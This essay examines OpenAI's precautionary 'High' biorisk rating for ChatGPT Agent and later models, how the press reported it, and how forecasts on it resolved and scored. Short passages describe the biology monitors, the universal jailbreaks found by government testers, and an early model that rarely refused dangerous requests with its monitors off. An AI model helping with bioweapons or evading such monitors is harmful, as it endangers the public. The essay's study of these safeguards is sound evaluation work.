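The cumulative argument is weak evidence that ChatGPT Agent had crossed the threshold. It shows that a series of small gains could add up to High, but not that these gains did, and the latest gain on the 350 virology questions was zero. To know whether the total was enough, OpenAI would have needed to estimate where the threshold lay, and none of its tests provided that estimate.

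The argument applies almost as well to o3, which OpenAI rated below High but described in the same report as on the cusp. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of the system card, complains that OpenAI never explained why o3 fell short. One possible reason for the different treatment is that ChatGPT Agent was better at searching. Another is that the safeguards were ready. OpenAI was still putting them in place in June, so acting on the same uncertainty in April would probably have meant delaying o3. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason, but it would explain why two models with such similar scores were treated differently.

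OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model, treating it as High while again saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

### The safeguards that came with the rating

OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons, and to avoid detailed practical advice on research that could be used for good or harm. With training alone, the model responded safely to 88% of difficult prompts written by specialists, compared with 78% for o4-mini, so OpenAI added two automated monitors that cover all of the product's traffic. The first quickly flags conversations about biology, and the second, a slower reasoning model, determines whether the user may see the response. OpenAI set the monitors to catch as much as possible, accepting that they would sometimes block legitimate work. It also bans users who seek dangerous help,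 may report extreme cases to the police, and pays outside researchers to find weaknesses. Additional security controls are meant to prevent theft of the helpful-only version. These protections cover misuse by experts as well as novices, which goes further than the definition of High requires. OpenAI planned to give vetted biodefense and life-science customers a less restricted version. Before the launch, British and American government institutes and the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses that testers had found.

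## How was the designation read, and did it settle the forecasts?

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI announced its decision to "treat this launch as High capability", while saying that it had no definitive evidence. Some press coverage left out this caveat, which made the decision sound like a finding about the model.

### How the press worded it

Nolan (2025) made the strongest claim about the designation, in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*. This Fortune article was published the next day, and its headline ends with "dangerous bioweapon development". The text says that a High classification means the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is roughly how OpenAI defines the threshold, but Nolan presents it as something OpenAI had established about ChatGPT Agent. Further down, the article quotes the phrase "precautionary approach" and reports that Keren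 Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company lacked definitive evidence. People who saw only the headline missed these details and got the wrong picture.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept the word "treating" but left out OpenAI's caveat that it had no definitive evidence. Semafor wrote that OpenAI treated the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", but OpenAI used those words to describe what it lacked definitive evidence for. Semafor's example of such harm, designing a virus, also fits Critical better than High, which concerns known threats.

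*OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, was the most accurate of the three. It said ChatGPT Agent "might" help a novice, quoted both the decision and the caveat, and mentioned that the model had performed similarly to o3 on some tests.

If OpenAI had found that the model was High, a forecasting question about when it would first report a High model would be easy to resolve, but if it had only decided to treat the model as High, someone has to judge whether that counts.

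### Support and criticism

Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision on social media. In the posts that Nolan quotes, he conceded that OpenAI "can't say for sure" that the model could enable a novice to cause severe harm, but argued that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Barak also replied to the argument that the risk isn't real because models only provide information a search would turn up. That may have been true in 2024, Barak wrote, but it "is definitely not true today". Materials are less of an obstacle for biological threats than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skills. Without safeguards, Barak argued, ChatGPT Agent could narrow the gap in knowledge.

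This is a decent answer to the Manifold trader who thought materials were the real obstacle and gave a student's design for an atomic bomb as an example. It is less convincing about laboratory skills. In the 2026 trial with 153 beginners, AI models from mid-2025 didn't help more people finish the core tasks.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, made the opposite criticism of OpenAI. Stein-Perlman agreed that ChatGPT Agent might meaningfully help novices, but thought OpenAI hadn't ruled this out for earlier models either. In April, o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

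Stein-Perlman also found it very unclear which test results would concern OpenAI. This also makes it hard for sceptics to argue that the evidence was too thin, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much evidence the company requires.

The designation also changed OpenAI's case for releasing a model. Until then, the company could say its models weren't capable enough to be dangerous in this way. With ChatGPT Agent, Stein-Perlman pointed out, it relied on safeguards for the first time. Stein-Perlman judged them moderately robust but doubted that banning users would work, since they can open several accounts. The weakest assumption was that users wouldn't find lasting jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). It was also unclear whether OpenAI was claiming to have met its own security standard for High.

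The warmest praise came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran called acting without definitive evidence the kind of precaution essential with new technologies. Teran reported OpenAI's conclusion that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives the company time to notice. But Teran thought the real test would be how the safeguards performed in practice, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch misuse.

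According to Transformer, the UK's AI Security Institute found seven "universal" attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. SecureBio's more recent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is less reassuring about the model's own training. It describes an early version of OpenAI's latest flagship model that rarely refused dangerous requests in one test when the separate monitoring systems were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the monitoring would have protected the public from this weakness.

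### How the survey question resolved

In May 2025, AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* said that the question about a High CBRN score would resolve "AMBIGUOUS" because OpenAI's new framework tracked that category differently. The survey's organizers later changed their minds, and Epoch AI, which analyzed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, lists the question as resolved YES. It lists the persuasion question as N/A because OpenAI had removed that category.

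The change of framework is a weak reason to void the CBRN question. Both versions of the framework have nearly the same test about novices, and neither a version 2 rating nor a pre-mitigation score accounts for safeguards.

The precautionary wording is a bigger problem. The question was whether OpenAI would report a system "as having" a score of High, and OpenAI reported only that it was treating one as High. The organizers could reasonably count this, because a precautionary rating triggers the same safeguards as any other, but a strict reader could just as reasonably have answered NO.

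Forecasters on Metaculus seem to have expected a strict reading. Their version of the question stood at 40% nine days before the designation, and the forecast should then have risen to almost 100% if they thought the designation counted. A copy of the Metaculus page from July 2026 shows 10%, which is probably the final forecast because the question closed at the end of 2025. The page also shows no resolution, although Metaculus had scheduled one for 1 January 2026. With so few forecasters, the 10% could be an accident, but it's hard to explain if most of them thought the designation counted.

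### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0. Lower scores are better. A 30% forecast for something that happens scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49. Forecasts on a void question are not scored.

| Forecast of High in CBRN by the end of 2025 | Score if YES | Score if NO |
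|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey, 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Metaculus on 8 July 2025, 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Harvard group on Metaculus, 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Metaculus in the July 2026 copy, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Coin flip, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Of the four groups of forecasts, the Harvard group's, which looked like an outlier in February 2025, did best if the answer is YES and worst if it is NO. The other three did worse than a coin flip if the answer is YES.

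The resolution also affects how accurate the survey looks across OpenAI's framework. According to AI Digest, the cybersecurity and autonomy questions both resolved YES under the old framework because of deep research and o3-mini. The median forecasts for those questions, 60% and 65%, have an average score of 0.14. Adding CBRN as a YES raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than guessing 50% every time. The survey would have looked rather good if the organizers had kept to their May 2025 plan.

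Some respondents did better than the median. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had done "fine" on the questions about OpenAI's framework and much worse on those about AI companies' revenue.

A single score can't show that 30% was a bad forecast. Someone whose 30% forecasts are perfectly calibrated will get 0.49 on three out of every ten of them. A mistake in the reasoning behind the 30% would be better evidence against it, and Epoch AI thinks it has found one.

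### Has any model met the definition?

Epoch AI writes that respondents' doubts about help for novices "turned out wrong" and that GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, "seems to have met this bar".

That is a stronger claim than OpenAI was making about its models before or after GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) presents that model's rating as a precaution, and more than a year later the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concludes that a much more capable model should be "precautionarily treated as High". If OpenAI had established that GPT-5.2 could help novices, it would be odd for it to rate the model's successor High as a precaution.

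OpenAI used four tests to judge whether GPT-6 Astra was High. Each had an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts performed. The model refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
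| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts the model as above the threshold on three of the four tests, but on one of these, the test of tacit knowledge, the model is above it only if refusals count as correct. OpenAI also thinks this test and the one with unpublished protocols may now be too easy to be useful, and is considering retiring both. The virology test is the only one that the model clearly passed and that OpenAI isn't considering retiring.

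These tests, like those for ChatGPT Agent, measure what a model knows, and OpenAI draws the same kind of conclusion from them. It writes that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people "may ultimately change this conclusion".

However, the summary of the same assessment says that OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" the High level in biology and chemistry, and does not mention precaution. OpenAI had shortened its own finding much as Fortune had in a headline the year before.

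The newest models raise the same difficulty. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the card's summary, where OpenAI determined that both models "meet" the High threshold in biology and chemistry. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) accordingly reported without qualification that the models were High.

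OpenAI's High rating in biology is probably still a precaution. If it had become a finding between September and November, the evidence from biology should have improved. Instead, Mowshowitz notes that results on the High-level biology tests got slightly worse, and SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct jump in biological capability. OpenAI may have new results from a study of novices, but it seems more likely that the summary leaves out the qualification again.

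In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI at first could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and less than four weeks later it wrote that the model was. This is probably because cybersecurity capability is easier to test. Testers can watch a model attack a computer system directly, but finding out whether it helps a novice in biology takes months of laboratory work with human participants.

Epoch AI's claim has some support. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study did much better with AI, and GPT-5.2 is newer than the models in the laboratory trial where AI made little difference. But a YES on the survey question doesn't show that respondents were wrong about novices. They may have been wrong only in assuming that OpenAI would wait for proof.

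### The questions about dates and capabilities

The lone Metaculus forecaster who expected OpenAI to report a High model in biology on 14 April 2026 was 271 days late if the designation of ChatGPT Agent counts. But the question asked when OpenAI would first report that a system "has achieved" the level. On a strict reading, that may not have happened until 3 September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "reaches" High, which would make the forecast 142 days early.

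The companion question about self-improvement, which Bayesian copied to Manifold, has a much clearer answer. In the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and called it the first such model it was deploying externally. That should resolve Bayesian's market to the second half of 2026, which traders had given an 11% chance. The median forecast on Metaculus, 16 December 2028, was 760 days too late.

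Mowshowitz's own market was still open on 19 April 2026, nine months after the designation. This was consistent with its rules, which require him to be 90% confident. He can't reach that confidence from a statement by OpenAI that it lacks definitive evidence.

Mowshowitz may now choose the market's answer about cyberattacks over the one about novices. In September 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is very close to the cyberattack answer, which traders had given a 15% chance. To choose the biological answer, Mowshowitz would have to be confident that a model could help novices create a known threat before any model could carry out such attacks. The tests published so far hardly justify 90% confidence in that order.

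The designation also doesn't settle Manifold's market on an end-to-end plan for producing bioweapons, because somebody still has to judge whether a model can produce a detailed enough plan. That market runs until the end of 2026.

Forecasts about the next level are still open, including the lone Metaculus forecaster's date of 16 August 2027 for a Critical model in biology. *AI and Biological Risk* predicts that in late 2026 AI will be able to help experts develop novel biological weapons, which is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical. In September, GPT-6 Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for that level. Mowshowitz doubts that the GPT-6.2 models deserve a Critical rating in biology, but isn't confident about it.
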